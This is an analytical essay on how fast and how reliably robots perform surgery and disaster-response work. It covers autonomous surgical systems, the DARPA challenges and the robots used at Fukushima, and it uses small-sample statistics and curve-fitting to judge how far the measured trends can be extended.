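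Beginners are slower with a robot than by hand. In *Robot-Assisted Microsurgery Has a Steeper Learning Curve in Microsurgical Novices* (Struebing, Weigel and colleagues, 2025), 16 medical students joined the ends of synthetic blood vessels 2 millimetres wide. Each student made five joins by hand and five with Symani, a teleoperated robot for very fine surgery. Half the students used the robot first.

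The students took 57% longer per join with the robot, averaging roughly 40 minutes compared with 26 by hand, a difference of 14.7 minutes. The difference shrank with practice. Struebing and colleagues report that joins took 2.5 times as long with the robot at first and 1.5 times as long by the end, although their average times per stitch suggest a starting ratio nearer 1.8. The students were still getting faster when the study ended, so five joins were too few to show where the difference would level off.

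The quality of the final joins was similar with both methods, but the one person who scored the videos knew which group each student was in and how many joins the student had made, which could have biased the scores. Students who started with the robot did better on their first join by hand than students with no earlier practice at joining vessels, possibly because they had already learned how to join a vessel, whatever the tool.

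Experienced surgeons gain some speed from a robot, but mainly in stitching. *Robotic versus laparoscopic intracorporeal anastomosis learning curve* (Dhadlie, Larkins and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 studies of surgeons joining bowel inside the abdomen. In the one clinical study that directly compared robotic and laparoscopic surgery for this step, surgeons stitched and tied knots faster with the robot, but their operations took longer overall. Complication rates were similar across the studies. In the smaller series, surgeons needed between 11 and 44 operations to become proficient with the robot, though the studies defined proficiency differently.

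The review found no randomised trial of this step in patients, but there is better-controlled evidence from animals. In *Robotic-assisted versus laparoscopic bowel anastomoses*, Haney, Kowalewski and colleagues (2023) had the same people use both methods on pigs in random order. The participants scored higher with the robot and found the work less tiring. *Robotic intracorporeal anastomosis enhances technical precision while reducing surgeon cognitive load*, a study of eight experienced surgeons in Australia, reports similar results for gastric bypass operations. That study was observational, so the choice of patients or surgeons might explain part of the difference.

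Randomised trials of whole operations give mixed results. In ROLARR, a trial of 471 rectal cancer patients (Jayne and colleagues, 2017), surgeons had to switch to open surgery in 8% of robotic operations and 12% of ordinary keyhole ones. Chance could explain that difference, and the robotic operations took over half an hour longer. In a larger trial in China, with about 1,200 patients (Feng and colleagues, 2022), 16% of the robotic group had complications in the month after surgery, compared with 23% of the keyhole group. So a robot can help patients even when it doesn't save time, at least with experienced surgeons operating deep in the pelvis, where hand-held instruments are hard to manoeuvre.

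### A humanoid at the operating table

Da Vinci is a special-purpose machine. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a general-purpose humanoid could do the same job. The team, at the University of California San Diego, had a surgeon at a console control a Unitree G1 holding surgical instruments made for human hands.

The G1 had to find each port with its head camera and then calculate how to move its wrists so that the instrument pivoted there, whereas da Vinci's arms fix the pivot mechanically. When the G1 traced a straight line, the instrument's tip strayed by about 1.3 millimetres. When it traced a circle with a radius of 40 millimetres, the error was about 10 millimetres, compared with typically about 1 millimetre for surgical robots in clinical use. The team blames small errors in measuring the instruments and ports,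 which the long shaft magnifies. The robot also followed the surgeon's hand with a delay of 156 milliseconds, just over the 150 that researchers consider desirable.

Before the animal operations, people tried two bench tasks with three sets of equipment. In one, they moved rubber rings between pegs. In the other, a standard exercise for trainee surgeons, they moved six small objects across a board and back.

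| Task and participants | Hand-held wristed tools | Humanoid | Da Vinci |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rings, 12 novices and 6 surgeons | 64 s | 75 s | 43 s |
| Six objects, 8 junior surgeons | 1,234 s | 765 s | 147 s |
| Six objects, 5 senior surgeons | 450 s | 273 s | 78 s |

The senior surgeons took 3.5 times as long with the humanoid as with da Vinci. They were faster with the humanoid than by hand, but this is only weak evidence for the humanoid, because the hand-held tools had wrists and were unfamiliar. Participants had only about five minutes to practise, and *LapSurgie* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same laboratory, describes such tools as very difficult to use without extensive training. The senior surgeons' average time by hand exceeded the exercise's normal limit of 300 seconds. They would probably have done much better with ordinary straight instruments.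 The novices' ring results are identical in the two papers, so the later paper doesn't independently confirm the earlier one.

The team then removed the gallbladders of two live pigs, with the same senior surgeon at the console both times.

| Stage (minutes:seconds) | First pig | Second pig |
|---|---|---|
| Robot starts until first cut into tissue | 4:31 | 2:12 |
| Exposing the duct and artery | 15:42 | 6:19 |
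| Clipping them, by hand | 4:04 | 3:19 |
| Freeing the gallbladder from the liver | 31:58 | 23:08 |
| Active console time, as published | 56:15 | 31:59 |

The second operation took 43% less console time by the published totals, but its four stages add up to 34:58, longer than its published total, so the reduction may have been smaller. The surgeon's practice, a better robot position or an easier animal could each explain the reduction. Liang and colleagues write that the surgeon worked rapidly, but their study included no pigs operated on by hand or with da Vinci for comparison.

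Console time also excludes pauses. The team sometimes had to stop and recalibrate because the robot's base drifted slightly and the pigs' breathing moved the ports. They positioned or recalibrated the robot eight times in the first operation and four times in the second. Five pauses across the two operations lasted more than three minutes. The robot also overheated at times, and the surgeons wanted it to have more strength and a wider range of motion.

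A human assistant held the camera and pulled tissue aside for most of both operations, though a second humanoid took over briefly in the first. Surgeons clipped the duct and artery with hand-held instruments because the robot had no suitable clip applier. By the teleoperation test, the G1's body is good enough for much of a gallbladder removal, but it isn't yet good enough for a patient. The four members of the surgical team who answered a survey rated its clinical readiness at 2.5 out of 5.

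### Levels of surgical autonomy

To describe how much a surgical robot does by itself, researchers use a scale from 0 to 5 that Yang and colleagues proposed in 2017. The version below follows *Autonomous Robotic Surgery* (Rivero-Moreno, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024).

| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Copies the surgeon's movements | Controls everything | Da Vinci |
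| 1 | Guides or restricts the movements | Controls the instruments | Software that keeps a tool out of a forbidden area |
| 2 | Carries out a task the surgeon has specified | Sets up the task and supervises | Drilling a hole in the inner ear for an implant |
| 3 | Plans a task, carries it out and adjusts the plan | Approves the plan | Stitching intestine |
| 4 | Plans and carries out a series of tasks | Supervises | None as of 2024 |
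| 5 | Does the whole operation | Nothing | None as of 2024 |

The level describes who makes the decisions and doesn't measure how hard the task is or how well the robot does it. A machine that draws blood and one that stitches intestine are both at level 3. The levels are also hard to apply consistently. Rivero-Moreno and colleagues put da Vinci at level 0 in one entry of their list of milestones and at level 2 in another, for operations on the base of the tongue.

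### Stitching intestine

Some surgical movements are quite easy to automate. Tying one knot through a port can take a surgeon up to three minutes. Avram and colleagues describe a robot that tied one in 33.7 seconds with a fixed program, and in 25.8 seconds after learning from 50 earlier runs.

Joining two ends of intestine is much harder, because the tissue is soft and slippery and the join must not leak. The robot needs detailed imaging, tissue tracking and planning, as Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis*, point out. Their machine, the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), works as follows:

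1. A surgeon exposes the two edges of tissue.
2. The robot measures their shape and thickness and plans where to put each stitch.
3. The surgeon approves the plan, and the robot starts sewing.
4. If the tissue moves or deforms too much, the robot stops and asks whether it should make a new plan.

In tests on tissue outside the body, STAR placed stitches more accurately and consistently than expert surgeons working by hand or with a teleoperated robot, according to *Breaking Barriers in Robotic Soft Tissue Surgery* (Saeidi, 2021), an early version of the paper. Consistency matters because a single wide gap between stitches can leak. Robotics 24/7's *Johns Hopkins STAR Performs First Robotic Laparascopic Surgery Without Human Guidance* quotes Axel Krieger, who led the research at Johns Hopkins University, as saying that STAR operated on four animals with "significantly better results than humans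 performing the same procedure", but four animals are too few to establish that.

Avram and colleagues report that in live pigs, STAR placed 66.28% of its stitches correctly at the first attempt, which fits 57 stitches out of 86. The robot averaged 0.34 corrections per stitch, almost exactly the share it missed the first time, so one correction was usually enough. Missing a third of first attempts might rule out a factory robot, but in surgery a miss mostly adds time if the robot detects it before pulling the thread tight.

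The early version of STAR was also slow. In the first operations on live pigs, in 2016, it took between half an hour and an hour to sew a join that a surgeon working by hand finished in about eight minutes. Those were open operations, which give a surgeon's hands plenty of room. People take much longer to stitch in keyhole surgery, so the same robot would compare better there.

### Clipping and cutting around the gallbladder

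STAR needed specially marked tissue and followed a rigid plan, according to Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig*. Krieger's group later built a system that learns from surgeons instead. The system, described by Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *SRT-H*, uses two policies. A high-level policy chooses the next instruction based on the scene and gives it in ordinary language, such as an order to grab the gallbladder. A low-level policy turns it into instrument movements. If a movement goes slightly wrong, the high-level policy can issue a correction, such as moving the left arm a little to the left. A person can also give instructions by voice.

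The robot learned from videos of surgeons operating on dead pigs, with captions describing each task. It then clipped and cut the duct and artery of eight excised pig gallbladders it had not seen before, and succeeded every time. This part of the operation consists of 17 tasks and takes minutes. The robot took longer than a surgeon, but its results were comparable to an expert's, according to Neuroscience News' *Robot Achieves Complex Surgery Autonomously Through AI Training*.

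SRT-H moved da Vinci instruments, which surgeons already use for the same job, so the experiment mostly tested the policy. Kim and colleagues write that SRT-H worked without human intervention, while *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* mentions "only routine help from humans". Both can be true if people did routine tasks around the robot without guiding its movements. The robot did neither the dissection that exposes the duct nor the separation of the gallbladder from the liver, and those two stages took up most of the console time in the live pigs.

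### Appendectomies in live rabbits

Yee and colleagues in Seoul tested a learned policy on living animals. They first clipped small sensors to a surgeon's ordinary keyhole instruments. An instrument that passes through a port has only four degrees of freedom, so a motion sensor and a distance sensor were enough to track it. A third sensor recorded whether the jaws were open. The surgeon made 849 usable recordings on four rabbits, and the team trained the policy on them without demonstrating the task with a robot.

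Two general-purpose robot arms then operated on four other rabbits under shared autonomy. The surgeon placed the instruments and pressed a key to indicate which of four phases the policy was in: reaching for the appendix, lifting it, bringing up the second instrument or cutting. The policy moved both instruments and switched on the electric current that cuts and seals the tissue.

The robot completed the appendectomy in three of the four rabbits, in 14.7, 16.8 and 34.2 seconds. In the fourth, the left arm started close to the limits of its joints, and a safety program stopped it before the policy could act. The surgeon finished by hand. All four animals were healthy a week later.

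The recordings of the surgeon total 135 minutes, or about 9.5 seconds per attempt. The robot averaged 21.9 seconds, 2.3 times as long. This comparison is rough because most of the recordings were rehearsals without current, and a real cut may take longer.

The robot was slower partly because the team limited its instruments to 50 millimetres per second. The surgeon's instruments moved at up to 110, excluding the fastest 1% of measurements. If they had always moved at 110, the limit would have made the robot take 2.2 times as long. Much of the surgeon's motion must have been slower, so the limit can't explain the whole difference, and certainly not the 34.2 seconds taken on one rabbit.

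The surgeon had to choose the phase because the program for recognising it from camera images, which was trained on a different camera set-up, matched the surgeon's judgement only 24.6% of the time. In simulation, relying on such a program had already cut the share of runs that safely reached and gripped the tissue from 81% to 25%. So the robot could make the movements of a short operation but couldn't reliably identify which phase the operation was in.

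The policy was gentler on the ports than the human operators were, keeping each instrument within 0.84 millimetres of its pivot point. Every error above the 5-millimetre safety limit that day happened while a person was teleoperating the arms, though people probably did the more awkward positioning.

### What small numbers can prove

Like any short perfect run, eight successes out of eight can't rule out a fairly unreliable robot. If a robot fails with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent, it succeeds eight times in a row with probability (1 − p)⁸. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set this equal to 5%:

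- (1 − p)⁸ = 0.05
- p = 1 − 0.05^(1/8) = 0.31

A robot that fails 31% of the time would therefore still have one chance in twenty of a perfect score. This is a one-sided 95% bound. The same method gives these limits for the other experiments:

| Experiment | Result | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperated humanoid, live pigs | 2 of 2 | 78% |
| SRT-H, excised gallbladders | 8 of 8 | 31% |
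| Rabbit appendectomy | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| Rabbit appendectomy, without the aborted case | 3 of 3 | 63% |

The true failure rates may be far lower. SRT-H could fail 1% of the time and still have produced the same result. To show with the same confidence that a robot fails less than 1% of the time, its makers would need 299 consecutive operations without a failure.

Surgeons injure the main bile duct in roughly 3 of every 1,000 keyhole gallbladder removals. To show that it does no worse, a robot would need to complete about 1,000 operations without such an injury. One injury would raise that number to nearly 1,600.

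Counting smaller events, such as stitches, reduces the uncertainty a little. STAR's 66% comes from 86 stitches in four pigs, so the true rate for those pigs probably lies between about 56% and 76%. But stitches in one animal share the same tissue, lighting and set-up, so they provide less information than 86 stitches in 86 pigs would. These calculations also don't account for a change of conditions. The 31% applies to more excised pig gallbladders like the first eight, and the rate in living patients could be higher.

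### What a living body adds

Breathing moves the organs and the ports in a living body, whereas an excised organ lies still. Suppose a piece of tissue moves back and forth by 10 millimetres every four seconds. At its fastest it moves at about 8 millimetres per second, so a robot that responds 156 milliseconds late will then be about 1.2 millimetres off target. That hardly matters when lifting an appendix, but it is more than half the width of the vessels the medical students were sewing. Breathing under anaesthesia is regular, so a robot can reduce the error by predicting the next breath.

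Bleeding is less predictable. Blood can cover the tissue the robot is tracking, and the bleeding has to stop before the operation can continue. The second pig bled slightly from the liver and leaked some bile, and the team used suction and heat to treat both. An excised gallbladder has no blood supply, so SRT-H did not have to deal with bleeding. The rabbit policy did cut living tissue, but for only 10.8 seconds in total, with an instrument that seals as it cuts.

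Speed also matters when cutting with an electric current, because moving too slowly burns healthy tissue and moving too fast makes the tool snag. Surgeons adjust their speed as they watch the tissue. Autonomous robots have mostly used a fixed speed, and they damage more cells than surgeons do, according to studies cited in *Velocity Optimization via Thermal Imaging Enhances Autonomous Tumor Resection* (Riaziat, Ge and colleagues, 2026). Riaziat and colleagues used a heat-sensing camera to adjust a robot's speed as it cut around imaginary tumours in excised pig tongues. Compared with cutting at a fixed speed, this reduced heat damage by up to 52% and improved accuracy by up to 59%. They did not compare the robot with surgeons, so whether it performs as well as they do is still unknown.

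Anatomy also varies between patients. The duct and artery of the gallbladder can branch in unusual places, and inflammation can stick them to their surroundings. Surgeons therefore clip nothing until they have cleared the area and are sure what they are looking at. A second try can't undo a cut through the wrong duct. Avram and colleagues add that surgeons rely on scans taken before the operation and on their own experience, little of which appears in the videos a policy learns from.

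### What autonomous robots already do to patients

Autonomous machines already operate on people, mostly on tissue that doesn't move. In 2012, a robot cut the bone for a total knee replacement at a hospital in South Korea. Bone is rigid, so a plan based on a scan stays accurate once the leg is fixed in place. The machine can't distinguish between kinds of tissue and makes the cuts in its plan, according to Rivero-Moreno and colleagues. Other robots harvest hair for transplants, and some draw blood.

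Some machines also remove soft tissue. Lasers that correct eyesight reshape the cornea in a computed pattern while tracking the eye. In Aquablation, a treatment for an enlarged prostate, a surgeon marks the tissue to remove on an ultrasound image, and a robot cuts it away with a jet of water. The surgeon makes the plan, watches and can stop the machine, so this is roughly level 2.

Nobody seems to have reported an autonomous robot dissecting or stitching soft tissue inside a patient. Riaziat and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that commercial robots for soft-tissue surgery had little or no autonomy.

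Aquablation shows how fast a machine can be when the task suits it. In a randomised trial of 181 men, which Gilling and colleagues published in 2018, the robot's water jet removed the tissue in about 4 minutes, compared with 27 for surgeons doing the standard operation. The whole procedure took 33 minutes with the robot and 36 without it, because setting up the robot and planning the cut used up most of the time it saved.

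## What does disaster response show?

Robots at disaster sites are slow, and people still guide most of them. The winning robot in a 2015 disaster-response contest took about 44 minutes to complete a course that the organizer thought a person could finish in five. Robots are most useful in places that would injure or kill a person, where speed matters much less. They have become much better at crossing rough ground since 2015, but most still fail when they have to find and use equipment such as valves and fire extinguishers.

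### What the work demands

Engineers can prepare a factory or an operating theatre for a robot, but not a collapsed building. Rubble shifts under a robot's weight, and stairs and closed doors stop most wheeled machines. Smoke scatters light, which blinds ordinary cameras and laser scanners, though heat-sensing cameras can see through much of it. Water gets into joints and connectors, and radiation gradually destroys electronics. Concrete and rock absorb radio signals, so some robots drop small relay radios behind them. A robot that falls or jams may be out of reach and may block the next one.

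A robot that sprays water on a warehouse fire replaces a firefighter, so its results can be compared with a crew's. Inside a melted-down reactor, there is no human performance to compare with because nobody could survive the radiation long enough to do the work, so a robot there only has to be better than leaving the job undone.

### The DARPA Robotics Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, set up its Robotics Challenge after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident. At the finals, in California in June 2015, each robot had an hour to attempt eight tasks, which *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*, the official account, lists as follows:

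1. Drive a vehicle.
2. Get out of it.
3. Open a door and go through.
4. Turn a valve.
5. Cut a hole in a wall.
6. Do a surprise task, involving a switch or a plug.
7. Cross or clear rubble.
8. Climb stairs.

This was much harder than the 2013 trials, when teams had half an hour for each task and could reset their robots between tasks. Those robots were on tethers, yet only three of the 16 teams scored more than half the points, Robohub reports.

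KAIST's DRC-HUBO won the DARPA Robotics Challenge, completing all eight tasks in 44 minutes and 28 seconds. The next two teams took 50:26 and 55:15, according to The Robot Report. Gill Pratt, who ran the challenge for DARPA, estimated that a person could do the tasks in about five minutes, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA Robotics Challenge*. In Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust*, a journalist guessed that his kindergarten-age daughter could do them in ten. Both human times are guesses, but they suggest that the best robot took about four to nine times as long as a person.

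Many of the other robots fell. Popular Science's *Twilight of the Bipeds* reports that the University of Hong Kong's Atlas fell in the first minutes of its first run and again later. DRC-HUBO avoided much of the risk by kneeling and rolling on wheels on its knees wherever it didn't need to step or reach high. The result is stronger evidence for choosing a body that suits the task than for two-legged walking.

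Operators sat hundreds of metres away, interpreted the sensor data and told the robots what to do. DARPA degraded the radio link so that teams couldn't steer every movement. At times the link carried only 9,600 bits a second, so a 50-kilobyte photograph would take about 42 seconds to arrive. The robots therefore had to perform short actions by themselves, such as reaching or taking a few steps, while a person decided what came next. According to MIT Technology Review, Pratt cautioned that the robots' automation was still quite limited.

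Operators saved some runs, but their mistakes hurt others. The team from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon wrote software that stopped the robot when it detected a likely disaster, so a person could take over remotely. The team scored 14 of 16 points over two runs, and Atkeson, Babu and colleagues write that it was the only team to attempt every task without anyone having to touch the robot. ASME's *5 Lessons from the DARPA Robotics Challenge* reports that the team later concluded that preventing operator errors was the cheapest way to improve robots.

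### The Subterranean Challenge

DARPA's next rescue contest, the Subterranean Challenge, tested how well robots could search. In the final, held in a Kentucky cavern in September 2021, robots had an hour to explore an unknown course of tunnels, urban spaces and caves. They had to find 40 objects, including backpacks, phones and heated mannequins representing survivors. A team scored a point for each object it identified correctly and located to within 5 metres. Each team could send at most 45 reports, which discouraged guessing. Only robots could enter the course, and one person per team could command them, according to *UAVs Beneath the Surface* (2022).

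CERBERUS and CSIRO Data61 tied at 23 of the 40 objects in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) explains that CERBERUS won because it reported its last object with more than a minute left, while CSIRO Data61 reported its last with under 30 seconds left. No human search team ran the course, so there is no human score for comparison.

According to *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023), people also found seven of the 18 objects that Team MARBLE scored, using camera images that the robots sent back, and the team's supervisor stepped in manually five times.

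In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022), Robinson, Williams and colleagues used CSIRO's robots to test how much the operators contributed. Two expert operators ran 12 half-hour searches on a test site in Brisbane. In each search, three or four robots looked for 16 hidden objects. In half the searches, the operator could redirect or steer the robots. In the other half, the robots chose their own routes and the operator only checked their finds.

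| Total over six searches | Operator could direct the robots | Robots chose their own routes |
|---|---|---|
| Objects found in time | 90 of 96 | 79 of 96 |
| Distance travelled by all robots | 9,455 m | 8,324 m |
| Average speed, including stops | 0.28 m/s | 0.24 m/s |
| Falls and other safety incidents | 2 | 3 |
| Robot running time per incident | 4.6 hours | 3.0 hours |

The paper gives 81 objects for the self-directed robots, but its run-by-run results add up to 79, so the total probably includes two that came in after time ran out. One pair of searches accounts for seven of the 11 missing objects. An added obstacle had left only a narrow gap, and the robots got stuck in that area when they had no help. Across the other five pairs, the robots found only four more objects with an operator than without one.

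The robots could mostly explore without a person's directions, but a person had to sort their real finds from the false alarms. The developers had set the detectors to accept many false alarms to avoid missing objects in an unfamiliar place.

Familiar surroundings probably helped as well. In four earlier runs in natural caves, the same team's robots and operators found 16 of 44 objects, compared with 23 of 40 in Kentucky. The robots averaged about a fifth of normal walking speed, but a firefighter crawling through smoke is slow too, so this doesn't show that a person would search faster in a real fire.

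### How often robots fail in the field

Robinson and colleagues report 563 robot-minutes between safety incidents with an operator and 371 without. Those figures are about twice what the experiment allows. Each condition had six half-hour searches with 19 robots in total, which gives 570 robot-minutes. The published figures fit 1,140 robot-minutes, the total for both conditions. The table above uses the corrected time, minus the minutes robots spent stopped after an incident.

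Five incidents are also too few to show that operators made the robots safer. Across both conditions, there was one incident about every 3.7 hours, but the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11 hours. If each robot has an incident every three hours on average, a team of three robots gets through an hour without one about 37% of the time. In the experiment, a person walked behind each robot with an emergency stop, which a rescue team couldn't do in a burning building.

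Older machines had similar trouble. Jennifer Carlson and Robin Murphy reported in 2005 that ground robots in search-and-rescue and military use averaged 6 to 20 hours between failures. They counted every kind of breakdown, while Robinson and colleagues counted only safety incidents during short runs by freshly checked robots, so the two results can't show whether reliability has improved.

### Fukushima

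The damaged reactors at Fukushima Daiichi contain around 880 tonnes of hazardous material, much of it melted fuel, according to an AFP report on TerraDaily. Robots have removed about 0.9 grams, roughly a billionth of it, in two retrievals from Unit 2. *Decommissioning of Fukushima Daiichi NPS*, from Japan's Ministry of the Environment, dates these to November 2024 and April 2025. Both used a telescopic device like a fishing rod, which had limited reach and needed people on site to adjust its position by hand. An earlier attempt was halted in September 2024 when two of the device's cameras failed, Nuclear Engineering International reports.

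On 2 October 2026 the plant's operator, TEPCO, began using a much larger arm. According to IRID (2026), the research institute that led the project, the arm is 22 metres long, weighs 4.6 tonnes, has 18 axes of movement and had been in development since 2017. TEPCO had postponed its use four times, according to a Yomiuri report in Iwaki Minpo.

The arm has only 10 to 20 millimetres of clearance where it enters the containment vessel. At full length, an error of a twentieth of a degree at the base would move the tip by 19 millimetres. Operators therefore start programmed movements that engineers have rehearsed on full-size mock-ups, and monitor them through cameras and a virtual model, instead of steering the arm freely. They directly control a smaller two-armed machine that changes the arm's tools.

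TEPCO's *Unit 2 PCV Internal Investigation/Status of Fuel Debris Trial Retrieval* (2026) shows how a small fault can hold up such a project. Each joint of the arm has a brake that grips when the power is off. In July one brake wouldn't release, although the joint had passed its tests at another site. Electrical checks found nothing wrong and shaking didn't free it, so TEPCO decided the motor needed replacing. That repair was possible because the arm was still in its enclosure outside the reactor.

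Operators have worse options once the arm is inside. The replacement cameras can't withstand the radiation dose planned for the whole job, so the two-armed machine will have to swap them during the job. If every camera fails, operators can still withdraw the arm using its program and the virtual model. If a motor near the tip fails, they will cut off the tip, which ends the investigation.

The arm's first job is to cut away rails and cables with high-pressure water and scan the interior. Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* reports that debris removal should start in 2027 and will probably yield several grams. Large-scale removal is planned to start at Unit 3 in fiscal 2037. Japan's government and TEPCO also plan a consortium on AI-controlled robots for the site, according to Kim (2026), in *日 후쿠시마 원전 폐로에 'AI 로봇' 투입*.

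Remote machines do far better with intact fuel from the same unit's storage pool. Between June and 19 October 2026, remotely controlled cranes removed 126 of 615 fuel assemblies, which weigh a few hundred kilograms each. Each lift took just under an hour, Jiji Press reports. The assemblies have a known shape and weight, and the crew had practised on dummies, but nobody knows in advance how hard a lump of debris is or what it has fused to.

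The pool work also allows a rough comparison with people. At Unit 4, radiation was low enough for workers to operate the cranes beside the pool. They removed 1,535 assemblies in about 13 months, ending in December 2014. That is about 118 a month, compared with roughly 30 a month at Unit 2. But the lifting can't explain much of the difference. At an hour each, the 126 lifts at Unit 2 would fill only 16 eight-hour shifts, so transport, inspections and preparation must have taken most of the four months there.

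### Collapsed buildings and fires

Robots have searched collapsed buildings since at least 2001, when small tracked machines went into gaps in the World Trade Center rubble that were too narrow or too hot for people. They found human remains but no survivors. After the 2005 mudslide at La Conchita in California, a robot of this kind broke down within minutes in each of the two houses it entered. The number of people rescued is a poor measure of how well these machines work, because there may have been no survivors to find.

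Firefighting robots have a clearer use. During the Notre-Dame fire in Paris in 2019, commanders withdrew firefighters from parts of the cathedral and sent in Colossus, a tracked robot of about 500 kilograms that an operator steered remotely. It can spray more than 2,000 litres of water a minute, about four times as much as a typical hand-held hose. The robot was stronger and tolerated heat better than a firefighter, but a person still chose where to aim.

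### The rescue events in Beijing

Humanoid robots attempted firefighting tasks at a working fire station in Beijing in August 2026, a few days before the track events at the World Humanoid Robot Games. Each robot had 30 minutes to find two mock hazardous substances and send pictures of them to the judges, then find and close three open valves, and finally find and use a fire extinguisher. Twenty-three teams entered, but only 12 seem to have competed, and three of those finished, according to eWeek's *23 Humanoid Robot Teams Test Firefighting Skills* (2026).

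Rain and changing light made objects harder to recognise, and some robots that reached the right equipment couldn't operate it. One of the three finishers, from the Chinese company UniX AI, lined up correctly with the extinguisher only on the second of up to three tries its engineers had programmed. The Tiangong team completed only one stage. Ten days later, Team Tianjiao's Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds.

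It is unclear how much people helped the robots. According to Beijing Daily (2026), the rules for events of this type encouraged full autonomy but didn't require it. eWeek reports that some teams used virtual-reality equipment to adjust their robots shortly before a run, but doesn't say how each robot was controlled during the run. It also doesn't give a firefighter's time for comparison. A trained firefighter would probably need only a few minutes to complete the course, since most of the work is walking, turning valves and picking up an extinguisher.

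Robots did better that April on a rescue-style obstacle course in Beijing, which didn't involve tools. Van der Hoeven reports in *Tien Kung 3.0 Wins Robot Warrior Challenge with Fully Autonomous Run* that X-Humanoid's Tien Kung 3.0 passed swinging pendulums, crossed unstable ground and cleared obstacles without human help, while its rivals needed manual assistance or preset routes. Tien Kung was the only full-size humanoid in the contest, so its win is weak evidence about humanoids in general.

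### Mobility, perception and manipulation

Most of the progress since 2015 has been in mobility. That year, walking robots fell on open dirt, and the winning robot rolled instead of walking where it could. *ArtPlanner* (2023) notes that every team DARPA funded brought at least one legged robot to the 2021 underground final. Most of these robots had four legs, which makes balancing much easier. Tien Kung's run suggests humanoids are now catching up on rough ground.

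Robot perception has improved for some purposes. Robots can map an unknown tunnel and locate an object to within 5 metres, which is accurate enough for rescuers to know where to dig. But closing a valve requires accuracy of about a centimetre, and in Beijing, rain and poor light spoiled recognition.

Manipulation has probably improved least, though the contests don't measure it well. The underground robots never had to pick anything up. The 2015 robots turned a valve and cut through a wall, but operators chose their actions. If the Beijing finishers worked without such help, closing three valves and using an extinguisher in half an hour would be a real advance on 2015, even though nine of the 12 robots failed.

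## Can the measured trends be extended?

The sprint trend can't continue at last year's rate for another year, because the robot would have to accelerate faster than its feet's grip allows. Progress in handling objects matters more for everyday work, but the public measurements of it cover too short a time or have nearly reached their upper limit.

### Another year like the last

The best 100-metre time for a humanoid fell from 21.50 seconds in August 2025 to 8.64 seconds a year later, 40% of the earlier time. If it fell by the same ratio again, it would reach 3.47 seconds in August 2027, an average speed of 28.8 metres per second.

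Grip rules this out. With a friction coefficient of 1, which is generous for a shoe without spikes, a robot can't push forward with more than its own weight, so it can't accelerate faster than gravity (1 g, or 9.81 metres per second squared). Running in strides doesn't get around the limit, because the feet's average downward push over a whole stride still equals the robot's weight. From a standing start, distance is half the acceleration times the time squared, so the shortest possible time is:

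t = √(2 × 100 / 9.81) = 4.5 seconds

A robot that managed this would cross the finish line at 44 metres per second, still accelerating. To finish in 3.47 seconds, it would need a friction coefficient of at least 1.7.

Legs and motors will probably limit speed well before grip does. Tiangong Ultra seems to take 2-metre steps, so averaging 28.8 metres per second would require 14 steps a second instead of about six. More modest gains look possible. If the robot accelerated at 5 metres per second squared to its reported top speed of 17 metres per second and held it, it would run 100 metres in about 7.6 seconds, excluding reaction time.

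Extending the half-marathon trend gives an equally unlikely result. The winning time fell from 2:40:42 to 50:26 in a year, a ratio of 0.31. Another fall by the same ratio would bring it to 15 minutes and 50 seconds, an average speed of 80 kilometres per hour. Grip would not prevent a robot from holding that speed, and neither would air resistance. A robot with a drag area of 0.5 square metres would use about 0.9 kilowatt-hours to overcome air resistance over the whole race, well within the capacity of a 2.3-kilowatt-hour battery. But it would have to run at twice Tiangong Ultra's 1,500-metre speed for 14 times the distance. Ostriches, the fastest animals on two legs, reach about 70 kilometres per hour.

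An earlier extrapolation would have failed in the opposite direction. The record fell by about 5% a year between Cassie's 24.73 seconds in 2022 and the 21.50 seconds of August 2025. Extending that trend would have given about 20.5 seconds for August 2026.

### Two curves that start out alike

In exponential growth, a quantity rises by the same proportion in each period:

y = y₀e^(kt)

Here y₀ is the starting value, t is time and k is the growth rate. The robots' average speed over 100 metres rose from 4.65 to 11.57 metres per second in a year, so k is 0.91 and the speed doubles every nine months.

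A logistic curve starts out almost the same but levels off at a ceiling, L:

y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Growth is fastest at the midpoint, t₀, when y is half of L. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why the start of the curve contains little information about the ceiling, L. The growth rate of y is ky(1 − y/L). While y is much smaller than L, the term in brackets is close to 1, so growth is almost exponential whatever the ceiling is.

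A logistic curve has three unknowns, so two measurements can't determine it. The curves below all pass exactly through the winning speeds of 2025 and 2026.

| Assumed ceiling on average speed | When growth is fastest | Best 100 m in August 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 13 m/s | November 2025 | 7.8 s |
| 20 m/s | June 2026 | 5.8 s |
| 30 m/s | January 2027 | 4.9 s |
| No ceiling (exponential) | Never levels off | 3.5 s |

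A third result would determine where a logistic curve levels off, but that limit could be wrong. If the best time in 2027 were 7.5 seconds, the curve through all three results would level off at 7.4 seconds. If the best time were 7.0 seconds, it would level off at 6.8. Both curves would fit perfectly because a logistic curve has three adjustable numbers, so no data would be left to check either one against.

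Adding Cassie's 2022 result doesn't help either. Average speed rose by about 5% a year until August 2025 and then by 149% in one year. Proportional growth is constant on an exponential curve and always slows on a logistic one, so neither fits all three results. More likely, something about the effort itself changed in 2025.

Even several measurements may not be enough to predict where growth will stop. Sandberg and colleagues simulated five noisy readings from the first half of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1. Over 500 repeats, the estimated ceiling averaged 0.88, and individual estimates were far less certain. The researchers also describe S-shaped curves that are exactly exponential up to half the ceiling, so even perfect early data could not be used to estimate the ceiling.

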